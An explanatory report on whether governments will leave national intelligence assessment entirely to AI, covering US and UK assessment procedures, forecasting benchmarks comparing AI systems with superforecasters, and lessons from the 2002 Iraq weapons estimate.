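# Whether governments will leave national intelligence assessment entirely to AI

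## What a national intelligence assessment is and what leaving it to AI would mean

A national intelligence assessment is a judgement that a state's intelligence services make on a question of national importance. They draw on all the material available to them and deliver the assessment to the government's leaders in the services' name. Typical questions are whether a rival is building nuclear weapons, or what a neighbour intends to do with troops it has moved to a border. In the United States, the most formal document of this kind is the National Intelligence Estimate. In Britain, it is a paper of the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials based in the Cabinet Office. Most of these papers are secret, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, publishes one every year. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S.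 Intelligence Community* (2026) covers threats from drug trafficking to quantum computing.

People write national intelligence assessments, argue over them and approve them. AI now does part of the work, and in April 2026 the CIA disclosed its first AI-generated intelligence report. Asking whether a government will remove people from the process entirely requires knowing what they do in it.

### From collection to assessment

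The raw material comes from agents, intercepted messages, satellites, diplomats and the news. *National Intelligence Machinery*, a 2006 UK government booklet, describes what officials do with it. They evaluate how reliable the source is and how credible the information is, then analyse the material to pick out the significant facts. Finally, they either circulate it as a single-source report or combine it with other material in an assessment.

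The Joint Intelligence Organisation, whose staff write most of the British committee's papers, uses a jigsaw to explain the difference between analysis and assessment. Analysts identify the pieces and fit them together. Assessment adds a judgement about what the whole picture shows, the "so what?", although some pieces are never found.

In an invented case, satellites photograph twelve patrol boats of Country A at a base near Country B's main port. An intercepted order cancels naval leave. An agent reports that A's president wants a quarrel over shipping fees settled by autumn, and newspapers in both capitals have covered the quarrel for months. Analysis of this evidence can establish, say, that the boats could close the port for two weeks before they needed fresh supplies. A prime minister also needs to know whether A's president will give the order or is bluffing, and somebody has to judge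 that because no photograph will show it. "Assessment has to make choices," Lord Butler wrote in his 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, in extracts that The Independent printed.

All-source analysis draws on secret and open material of every kind. The secret part may be small. An earlier edition of the UK government's booklet *National Intelligence Machinery* (2001) noted that an assessment may or may not rely heavily on intelligence reports, which sometimes only confirm what diplomats and journalists have already written.

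### How the United States produces an estimate

A senior official, a military leader or the chair of a congressional committee can request a National Intelligence Estimate, and the Director of National Intelligence authorises the request, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, can also start one. Under the U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section, the Council consists of outside experts and senior analysts from the intelligence agencies, all of whom the Director appoints and can remove.

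A Council officer who specialises in a region or subject writes terms of reference that set the questions, the drafting duties and the timetable, and the agencies comment on them. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a case study of the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, reports that the drafter is often an analyst on loan from another agency, usually the CIA. The Council criticises the draft and sends it out for what officials call coordination, a term Treverton suggests may be something of a euphemism. Each agency reviews the text separately, and then their representatives meet to go through it line by line. They discuss the quality of the sources with the people who collected the material, and they assign a level of confidence to each of the estimate's main conclusions, known as key judgements. The Iran estimate took several rounds of these meetings, each lasting several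 days.

Agencies that still disagree can put their dissent on the record, and the Code provides for alternative views in the estimate itself. In the Iran estimate, for example, the agencies judged that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013 because it foresaw technical and management problems, and the published judgements include both its view and its reason.

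In the last step, the heads of the agencies meet as the National Intelligence Board, chaired by the Director, to approve the estimate. Once they agree, it goes to the president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress. According to *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, readers take the conclusions as the official position of one person, the Director.

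All this normally takes several months at least. The delay was useful in the Iran case. A nearly final draft in early June 2007 essentially repeated the agencies' 2005 view that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. New information had begun to arrive in the first half of that year, so the team reopened the work, checked whether Iran might have planted the new material, and re-examined the old judgements against it. The estimate the Board approved on 27 November ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes, and opened with the judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003.

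Insiders have criticized the process. According to the Congressional Research Service, John McLaughlin, then in charge of the estimates, told 9/11 Commission staff that estimates take too long and that negotiation waters down their judgements. The Service also quotes a 2004 review in which senior intelligence officials found that estimates rarely contain new analysis, and that preparing one consists mostly of compiling earlier papers and debating points of disagreement. That finding supports giving AI a larger role, since software can compile earlier papers in minutes. The debating is harder to hand over, because an agency commits itself to a sentence when its representative accepts it, and drafting the sentence faster doesn't secure that commitment.

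The procedure may have changed since these accounts. ODNI's 2026 list of standing rules, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes a directive on the Council but none on the Board, and says that ODNI is reviewing its policies. Line-by-line coordination also depends on agencies' willingness to share what they have with each other. The Jerusalem Post's *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term* reports warnings from former officials that disruptions to sharing could leave policymakers with an incomplete picture.

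### How Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee agrees a paper

The British route is shorter. The Assessments Staff, a team of analysts on loan from various departments and services, writes the draft. A Current Intelligence Group, which brings together experts on the subject from across government, scrutinises it. The paper normally goes to ministers only after the Committee has discussed and agreed it.

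The Board in Washington consists of intelligence chiefs. The British committee also includes senior officials from the departments that make policy, including the foreign, defence and interior ministries and the Treasury, so a paper reaches ministers with the agreement of the people who must act on it. Under the standards set by the office of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025), analysts should tell their readers when bodies cannot agree. The chair answers to the prime minister for supervising the committee's work, according to *Adrian Bird CB*, the Cabinet Office's page on the present chair.

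Both countries already skip the committee when they are in a hurry, but a named official still produces the assessment. In Britain, the Chief of the Assessments Staff can issue urgent papers on his or her own authority, according to the UK government in 2006. In the United States, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive Number 207* (2008) has the Council's officers write personal assessments for the president's daily briefing without coordinating them with the agencies, though the officers must explain where they depart from the agreed view.

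### Likelihood and confidence

Take the patrol boats again, and suppose the finished paper contains this key judgement:

*Country A is likely to blockade Country B's main port within the next three months. Our confidence in this judgement is low.*

"Likely" describes the probability of an event, which PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) puts at roughly 55 to 75 per cent. Its scale runs from "remote chance" (up to about 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (from about 95 per cent). PHIA prefers words to single figures because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 63 per cent would look more exact than it is.

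"Low" describes how firm the basis for the judgement is. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. In the invented case, the only evidence about the president's intentions comes from one agent whom nobody has been able to check. If that agent turns out to be repeating gossip, the estimate might suddenly fall from 65 to 20 per cent.

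The same judgement of "likely" could instead come with high confidence. The services would then have several well-placed sources around the president, all reporting that the president leans towards a blockade but could still decide against it. The odds would still be 65 per cent, but the next report would be much less likely to change them sharply. A prime minister who read the low-confidence version might sensibly spend a week getting better information. With the high-confidence version, there would be less to gain by waiting, and it would probably be time to reroute the tankers.

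People often confuse confidence with likelihood, usually by reading "high confidence" as "very likely". Services can be highly confident that something is improbable. They can also agree about an event and differ only in confidence. In the 2007 Iran estimate, for example, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt the agencies had detected covered Iran's entire nuclear weapons programme.

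For an American estimate, representatives of the agencies question the collectors about their sources before settling on a rating such as "moderate confidence." An AI can write the same words without any such review. If AI supplies the rating, readers need to know what, if anything, it is based on.

### Five steps of delegation

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to instructions. Given a thousand intercepts, it can translate them, summarise them and write a page on what they have in common. An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Asked about the patrol boats, it might search a database of images, find a gap in the dates and look for intercepts from the missing week before writing its answer. Today's agents are usually language models with access to tools.

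Such systems can take over an assessment to varying degrees, and a five-step scale is enough to show the differences that matter.

| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI searches | Finds, translates and sorts material | Analyse it, make the judgements, write and approve the paper |
| 2. AI drafts | Also writes the text | Make the judgements, correct the draft, approve it |
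| 3. AI judges, a person approves | Also reaches the key judgements and sets likelihood and confidence | Read every paper and approve or reject it before leaders see it |
| 4. AI judges, a person audits samples afterwards | Also sends papers directly to leaders | Check some of the papers later and answer for the system |
| 5. Nobody is involved | Everything | Nothing, until leaders read the result |

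Between steps 2 and 3, the job of answering "so what?" passes from people to the machine. An office can easily cross this line without noticing, however clear it is on paper, because a fluent draft already contains a conclusion, and an analyst who is short of time may tidy the prose and leave the conclusion alone. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. If an official approves sixty papers a day, the office is in practice near step 5, even if its rules place it at step 3.

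After the move to step 4, auditors find mistakes only once a paper has gone out. An auditor who finds in March that the February paper on the port was wrong can improve the system, but the prime minister has already rerouted the tankers. Nobody checks the papers that the auditors don't sample. Still, a named official has agreed in advance to answer for what the system sends out, and can switch it off.

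Sole reliance here means only step 5, in which no person drafts, reviews, approves or answers for an assessment before leaders use it. Partial delegation covers steps 1 to 4, in which AI does some of the work and named people do or approve the rest, though step 4 barely qualifies. A person answers for an assessment if a minister, a parliamentary committee or an inquiry can call them in to explain its conclusions, and they face some consequence if the explanation is bad.

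If a president asks a chatbot about Country A, that is not a case of sole reliance, because the reply does not come in the name of the intelligence services. The reply may influence the president more than any estimate does, which is a real but separate worry.

### Could, will and should

People discussing AI and intelligence assessment often mix up three questions: whether AI could do the work, whether governments will let it, and whether they should.

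Evidence about performance can go a good way towards settling whether AI could do national intelligence assessment. Researchers can give people and AI systems the same questions, wait, and see which were right. This works better for predictions ("will A blockade the port by October?") than for explanations ("why did A back down?"), and the UK government expects its assessments to provide both.

Predicting whether governments will leave national intelligence assessment entirely to AI means predicting how institutions will behave. The outcome depends on what the law requires, whom voters and legislators blame after a failure, and whether a leader would go to war based on an assessment that no person signed. Good performance makes adoption more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A government might reject a system that outperforms its own analysts because no inquiry could question it afterwards.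 Another might adopt a system that performs worse than its analysts because it is cheap, or because the leader is tired of the analysts' conclusions.

Whether governments should leave assessment entirely to AI also depends on how well it performs, and on how much one values being able to hold someone in a democracy accountable for the reasons given for going to war. People who agree about a system's accuracy can therefore still disagree about the decision.

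This report is about the second question, whether governments will. The answer would be yes only if papers routinely reached leaders in the services' name without anyone having drafted, reviewed, approved or agreed to answer for them. A single experiment would not be enough. A closed state could adopt this practice without announcing it, so the lack of a public example is weaker evidence against it in North Korea than in Britain.

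## How AI forecasts compare with human forecasts

The strongest argument for removing people from national intelligence assessment is that they may be making it worse. If a machine judges more accurately than the analysts who check its work, those analysts may introduce more errors than they correct, and every check takes time. New York University's Stern School of Business reports a live tournament that fits this argument well. People and AI models predicted which of two ventures on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products, would do better. All the ventures launched after the models' training data ended, so the data could not have included the results. The best model picked the winner nearly four times out of five, and the best person about three times out of five. Teams of people working with AI did no better than the best model alone.

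Predicting a product launch is very different from predicting a president's decision to blockade a port. But researchers have been scoring forecasts of political events for fifteen years, and AI systems now enter the same contests as people.

### The Brier score

Most of these contests use the Brier score, which began as a way to grade weather forecasts. For each question, the forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of (*o* − *p*)² over all the questions, so a lower score is better.

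Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a blockade at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.6. If the blockade happens, the first scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the second 0.4² = 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.36, so the more confident analyst gets the worse score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

Under this rule, where lower scores are better, an analyst who believes the chance is 65 per cent can expect a score of about 0.23 by reporting 65 per cent and about 0.29 by exaggerating to 90 per cent. Statisticians call such a rule proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average when they state what they believe.

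A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. If 5 in every 100 events on a list happen, a forecaster who writes "5 per cent" for each will score below 0.05 without reading any of them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares every model with such a base rate. For the same reason, a comparison between people and machines means little unless both answered the same questions or researchers adjusted for the difference.

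### The American forecasting tournaments

In 2010 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, launched the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme to find better ways of combining many people's forecasts. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, describes the tournament at the centre of the programme. Five teams from universities and industry recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year on political, economic and social events. Every day the teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them against actual outcomes and compared them with the simple average of forecasts from a separate group.

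After two years the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, was about 70 per cent better than that benchmark. An hour of online training improved its volunteers' accuracy by about 10 per cent. The project also gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast towards certainty, so that an average of 70 per cent might become 90. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because five people who lean the same way for separate reasons have stronger grounds together than any one of them has alone. The project called its best volunteers superforecasters, and they have been the human standard for AI forecasting ever since.

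The tournament also produced the best-known comparison with intelligence analysts. In its third year, 2013–14, analysts made forecasts in their own prediction market, where the price of a bet on an event serves as the event's estimated probability. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both from the company that grew out of the Good Judgment project, report that the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the analysts' market over 139 questions.

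Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler caution that this result doesn't prove that superforecasters beat analysts who could read secret material, although people often retell it that way. Nobody compared individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and the winning forecasts came from an algorithm that pooled the forecasts of superforecasters and ordinary volunteers. The government's case study also found that surveys combined with good algorithms produced better forecasts than markets did, so part of the gap may come from the method rather than the people. The result is still uncomfortable for the intelligence services, because the volunteers worked without access to their secret material.

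These contests included statistical models before they included language models. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition compared people with statistical models that project past figures forward, and tested whether people forecast better when they could see the models' predictions. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) re-examines the competition's data.

### ForecastBench

The main comparison between language models and superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. All its questions are about events that have not yet happened when the forecasters answer. Its "dataset questions" are made by applying templates to regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Its "market questions" come from prediction platforms and are more often about one-off events.

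In the original test, in 2024, superforecasters scored 0.096, members of the public 0.121, and the best language model working without the crowd's forecast 0.136 (lower is better), according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). By October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had passed the public and scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports. The Institute adjusts its later scores for the difficulty of the questions, so they aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. In January 2026 the gap with superforecasters was 0.017. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extended the trend and expected models to match superforecasters that November.

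In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material on each and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first publicly named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the Institute's preliminary leaderboard.

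"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test for Cassi gave a *p*-value of 0.41, which means that if the AI and the humans were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The data fit equal accuracy well, but they would also fit a small lead for either side.

The human forecasts are also old. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so people and current systems have answered different questions, and their scores can be compared only through the statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an obvious interest here, but the Institute concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*,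 some superforecasters also complained that, with several systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

The comparison in the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post puts AI at a disadvantage in one way. A reader pointed out that the post compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast.

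A more serious problem for applying these results to intelligence work is that forecasters could see the market price when answering the market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many of them improved on it. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Most forecasters would therefore have scored better by submitting the market price as their forecast, but a service assessing a secret weapons programme will rarely have a market price to use.

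### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids two of these problems. It gives the same new questions to AI forecasting programs, known as bots, and to ten paid experts whom it calls Pro Forecasters, and it hides the Pros' answers from the bots. It then takes the ten bots that did best on the other questions, combines their forecasts and compares that team with the combined Pros. A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the bots were worse. (The scale is Metaculus's own and has nothing to do with Brier points.)

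| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The AI bots made no visible progress against the human Pros for four seasons, and then the gap nearly closed. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which the Pros also answered. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest difference, which is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935).

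The best individual forecasters are still human. In a summer season ranking of individual people and bots, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

Building a top forecasting bot doesn't take a government's budget. Metaculus found that hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament. Within months, a government could probably have a bot that forecasts about as well as a panel of expert forecasters on public questions. The evidence that machines forecast badly dates from 2025, so it is no longer a good reason to expect governments to keep people in the process.

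### Tests closer to intelligence work

The typical Metaculus question is something like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Nobody seems to have published a test of language models against serving intelligence analysts, with or without secret material. The results in which machines match superforecasters and Good Judgment's forecasters beat the analysts' market are, even together, weak evidence that machines beat analysts. Each has the weaknesses already described, and the two are more than a decade apart.

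Some benchmarks use intelligence-style material. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) contains 5,525 questions about 415 geopolitical and strategic reports. The answers all come from the reports, so the benchmark measures whether a system can find and state what somebody has already written. That ability matters a good deal for searching and drafting, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the system can judge what a country's president will do.

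*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) comes closer to an analyst's situation by examining whether models can reason coherently about a war as it unfolds, using only the partial and noisy information available at each moment. It also describes earlier work which found that models revise their forecasts inconsistently, and usually too little, when new evidence arrives. An office that writes about the same crisis every week needs to revise its forecasts well, because a leader acts on the change since last week as much as on the current forecast.

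The same work explains why an intelligence service can't quickly find out how well a model forecasts by testing it on questions from old estimates. A current model's training data includes what happened afterwards. Asked in 2026 about Iran's nuclear programme in 2007, it may recall the outcome rather than forecast it, and instructing it to ignore what happened doesn't reliably prevent this. A fair test has to use events that haven't happened yet, so the service has to wait for the outcomes.

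### Consistency

Average accuracy can also hide unreliable behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they got credit only for being consistently right across repeated runs and variants.

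The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters to an intelligence service that has to count patrol boats in photographs.

Small error rates also add up over a long paper. Suppose an assessment depends on thirty separate readings of the evidence, and an AI system gets each one right 97 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all thirty will be right in only about 40 per cent of papers. Human drafters also make mistakes, and the American practice of circulating drafts among the agencies catches some of them. But an AI system can make mistakes that a person able to write the rest of the paper would not, such as miscounting boats, so its mistakes can be where no reviewer would think to look.

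### What forecasting scores leave out

A forecasting tournament needs questions with a deadline and a checkable answer. Many national assessments concern matters that nobody can settle for years, if ever, such as whether a president wants a war or is only trying to frighten a neighbour. Others can change the outcome they predict. If a warning that Country A will blockade Country B persuades B's allies to send ships, and A then backs down, the warning was useful but gets a very poor Brier score because the blockade didn't happen.

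Forecasting bots also work from different evidence than intelligence analysts do. The bots use news and public data, which come with plenty of context. A secret report may be a single sentence from an agent nobody can check, and an adversary may have planted it. None of the tournaments measures how well a system weighs such reports, although the analysts' own record of doing so isn't public either.

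Brier scores are also poor at showing mistakes about rare disasters. If each event in a set has a 3 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 3 per cent will score 0.0291 on average, and one who always says 1 per cent will score 0.0295. The second forecaster understates the danger by a factor of three, but scores only 0.0004 points worse. Detecting that difference with any confidence would take more than a thousand such questions, and no intelligence service has that many possible wars to score. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts that are well calibrated on average may therefore still be biased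 on the questions leaders care about most.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that a bare probability is hard for decision-makers to use because they also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI will help because it can answer follow-up questions at any hour and do a week of a person's research in thirty minutes. He may well be right about the convenience, but a Brier score grades only the probability, not the explanation that comes with it. Two systems can both give a blockade a 65 per cent chance, one because it has understood the president's position at home and the other because blockades often follow cancelled military leave, and they will score the same until the situation changes.

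### How slowly a record builds

Suppose a government tests whether its analysts or an AI forecast better by having both answer the same real questions in secret. For each question, it subtracts one Brier score from the other. Assume that the AI is better by 0.02 on average, slightly more than the gap between models and superforecasters in January 2026, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions.

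The uncertainty in the average difference is 0.2/√*n* after *n* questions. For a difference of 0.02 to stand clear of zero at the usual 95 per cent level, it must be at least 1.96 times that uncertainty:

*n* = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384 resolved questions.

Even 384 questions would be too few to detect a true advantage of 0.02 reliably. The advantage would pass the test only about half the time, because luck will push the measured difference below 0.02 as often as above it. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires about 785 questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but ten judgements about the same war provide much less evidence than ten judgements about unrelated events. *Foresight Arena* found that its design, with 50 rounds of forecasting, had only marginal power to separate forecasters whose scores were close.

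An intelligence service that resolved four suitable key judgements a month would take eight years to reach 384. By then its supplier would have replaced the model many times, and an old model's good record is only indirect evidence about a new one. Public tournaments can track progress because they ask hundreds of questions each season. Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that governments already trust human analysts, who have no such record either. But the analysts already have the job, and a minister who replaces them will need evidence to defend the change.

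### Shared error

A national assessment normally passes through several groups of people before it reaches a leader, and the value of this depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose five analysts each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority will be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. If copies of one model have the same error rate but all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. Averaging repeated runs of a model, as xAI did with eight runs for its ForecastBench entry, reduces random variation but can't remove a mistake that the model makes on every run.

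Human analysts are not independent either. They read the same reports and train in the same schools, and most American agencies made the same error about Iraq's weapons in 2002. Suppose that misleading evidence causes all five analysts to be wrong on 10 per cent of questions, and that they err independently on the rest, so that each is wrong 20 per cent of the time overall. Their majority is wrong about 11 per cent of the time, which is nearly twice the rate for five independent analysts but still much lower than the 20 per cent for a single analyst.

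Combining different models improves forecasts to some extent. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro forecasters, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Beyond ten, weaker bots began to lower the score, and in the summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Bots with different names may also use the same underlying model. The spring winner used GPT-5 for part of its research, and Cassi's January entry to ForecastBench used GPT-5 for part of its forecasting. When current models predict football results, they often make the same wrong pick, and going with the majority doesn't improve their accuracy.

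People might be a better source of different mistakes. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) separates two questions that are easy to run together: whether a model is more accurate than an existing forecast, and whether its disagreements help to correct that forecast's errors. Simple algebra shows why the answers can differ. If two forecasters have Brier scores *A* and *B*, and the average squared gap between their probabilities is *D*, then the average of their two forecasts scores

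(*A* + *B*)/2 − *D*/4.

If a panel of analysts scores 0.10, a model scores 0.12, and their forecasts typically differ by 0.3, then *D* is 0.09 and the combination scores 0.0875, which is better than either alone. If their forecasts typically differ by only 0.1, the combination scores 0.1075, which is worse than the analysts alone.

The formula also explains results like the one on Kickstarter. If the model scores 0.08, people score 0.20 and *D* is 0.10, the combination scores 0.115, which is worse than the model alone. For accuracy alone, people are worth keeping as long as they are roughly as accurate as the model and make different mistakes. The 2026 tournaments suggest that the best human forecasters are still about as accurate. Whether they keep making different mistakes depends partly on how an office works, because an analyst who reads the model's draft before forming a view will tend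 to repeat its mistakes.

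## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and the need for someone to answer

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded the following March, but investigators then found neither the stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme. Official inquiries in both countries spent months examining how the assessments had gone wrong. The case is an obvious example for people who want to keep human analysts, because the inquiries could question the analysts who wrote the assessments and governments could change the rules they worked under. The inquiries' findings support part of that argument, but they also contain some of the best evidence against it.

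### Three weeks' work

Senators asked for the estimate in September 2002, shortly before Congress voted on authorising a war. The agencies finished it in about three weeks, when an estimate normally takes several months. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) has a separate chapter on this haste. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed in 2004, thought the deadline mattered less. Its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) says that time pressure may have hampered the usual review, but mostly blames poor collection and the way analysts handled the evidence they had.

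| Weapons | Judgement in the estimate | Confidence | Main evidence | What investigators concluded after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade | Moderate | Purchases of aluminium tubes | Iraq had not tried to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants for making more | High | One Iraqi source, codenamed Curveball | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991–92 and had no mobile plants |
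| Chemical | Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tonnes of agents and was making more | High | Satellite images | Iraq destroyed its stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of new production |

In 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be casings for small rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

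This was a technical question that the agencies could have settled. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's rocket specialists, whose opinion had made the CIA more confident, later said they hadn't known those dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The CIA refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story and counted it as further evidence of a nuclear programme.

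The State Department's bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement, and the estimate recorded its view that the evidence showed "at most, a limited" effort. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. An Energy analyst who had attended the drafting meetings told the WMD Commission that nobody had pressed the department to agree, but also that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding. The commission learned this by questioning the analyst, and probably would not have found it in a file.

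### Curveball

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer whom a foreign intelligence service was questioning. Between January 2000 and September 2001, an American military intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports about mobile biological weapons plants. It did not try to check whether he was truthful, because it saw its role as passing reports on and left analysts to judge whether his information was believable. The analysts found it detailed and technically plausible. When satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the mobile plants used, analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them.

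The estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile plants, but all but one of them had supplied only a single report. The agencies had already declared one of these single-report sources a fabricator in May 2002. They had issued a notice about him but hadn't withdrawn his report, so analysts could discount it only if they remembered the notice and recognised the report as his.

At a lunch in late September or early October 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The representative added that the service would officially deny having said so. In December one of the division chief's subordinates argued at a heated meeting that the CIA shouldn't rely on Curveball, and the leading analyst on the subject argued that it could. A memorandum written the next day played down the doubts.

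Witnesses disagree about what happened next. The division chief says he warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations. McLaughlin remembers no such conversation. The division chief also says he mentioned the problem to George Tenet, the CIA's director, in a phone call around midnight the night before the speech. Tenet says the call was earlier in the evening and that they didn't discuss Curveball. The commissioners were confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, but couldn't establish how much. They found no evidence that anyone had told Powell. They noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials put it in writing and as it moved up the CIA.

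### What the inquiries delivered

The Senate inquiry took a year. Its staff, many of them former analysts, interviewed more than 200 people and obtained over 30,000 pages through almost 100 requests for further material. They asked specifically for intelligence that contradicted the agencies' conclusions, and tried to ignore what had emerged since the war so that they would see the evidence as the agencies' analysts had. The White House refused to give them the president's daily briefs. PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) quotes the inquiry's central finding, that the estimate's conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by" the underlying reports.

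In Britain, Lord Butler's committee heard 47 witnesses in under six months. According to its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the committee obtained a list of the intelligence behind each relevant Joint Intelligence Committee paper, including reports the drafters had rejected, and compared each paper with that intelligence. It also found that the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq left out the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about how limited the evidence was. Brian Jones, a defence intelligence expert, had objected to the dossier at the time, but his superiors overruled him based on a report they hadn't shown to his staff. In the statement printed in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), Butler said that Jones's concerns were justified.

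The inquiries produced an explanation, vindicated some of the dissenters and led to new rules. In 2004 Congress passed a law that led to common standards for American analysis. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), its reply to Butler, announced a senior officer to oversee the checking of sources, a permanent team to challenge draft assessments and a confidential channel for dissent in defence intelligence. It also created the post of professional head of analysis, whose office now publishes the British scale of likelihood.

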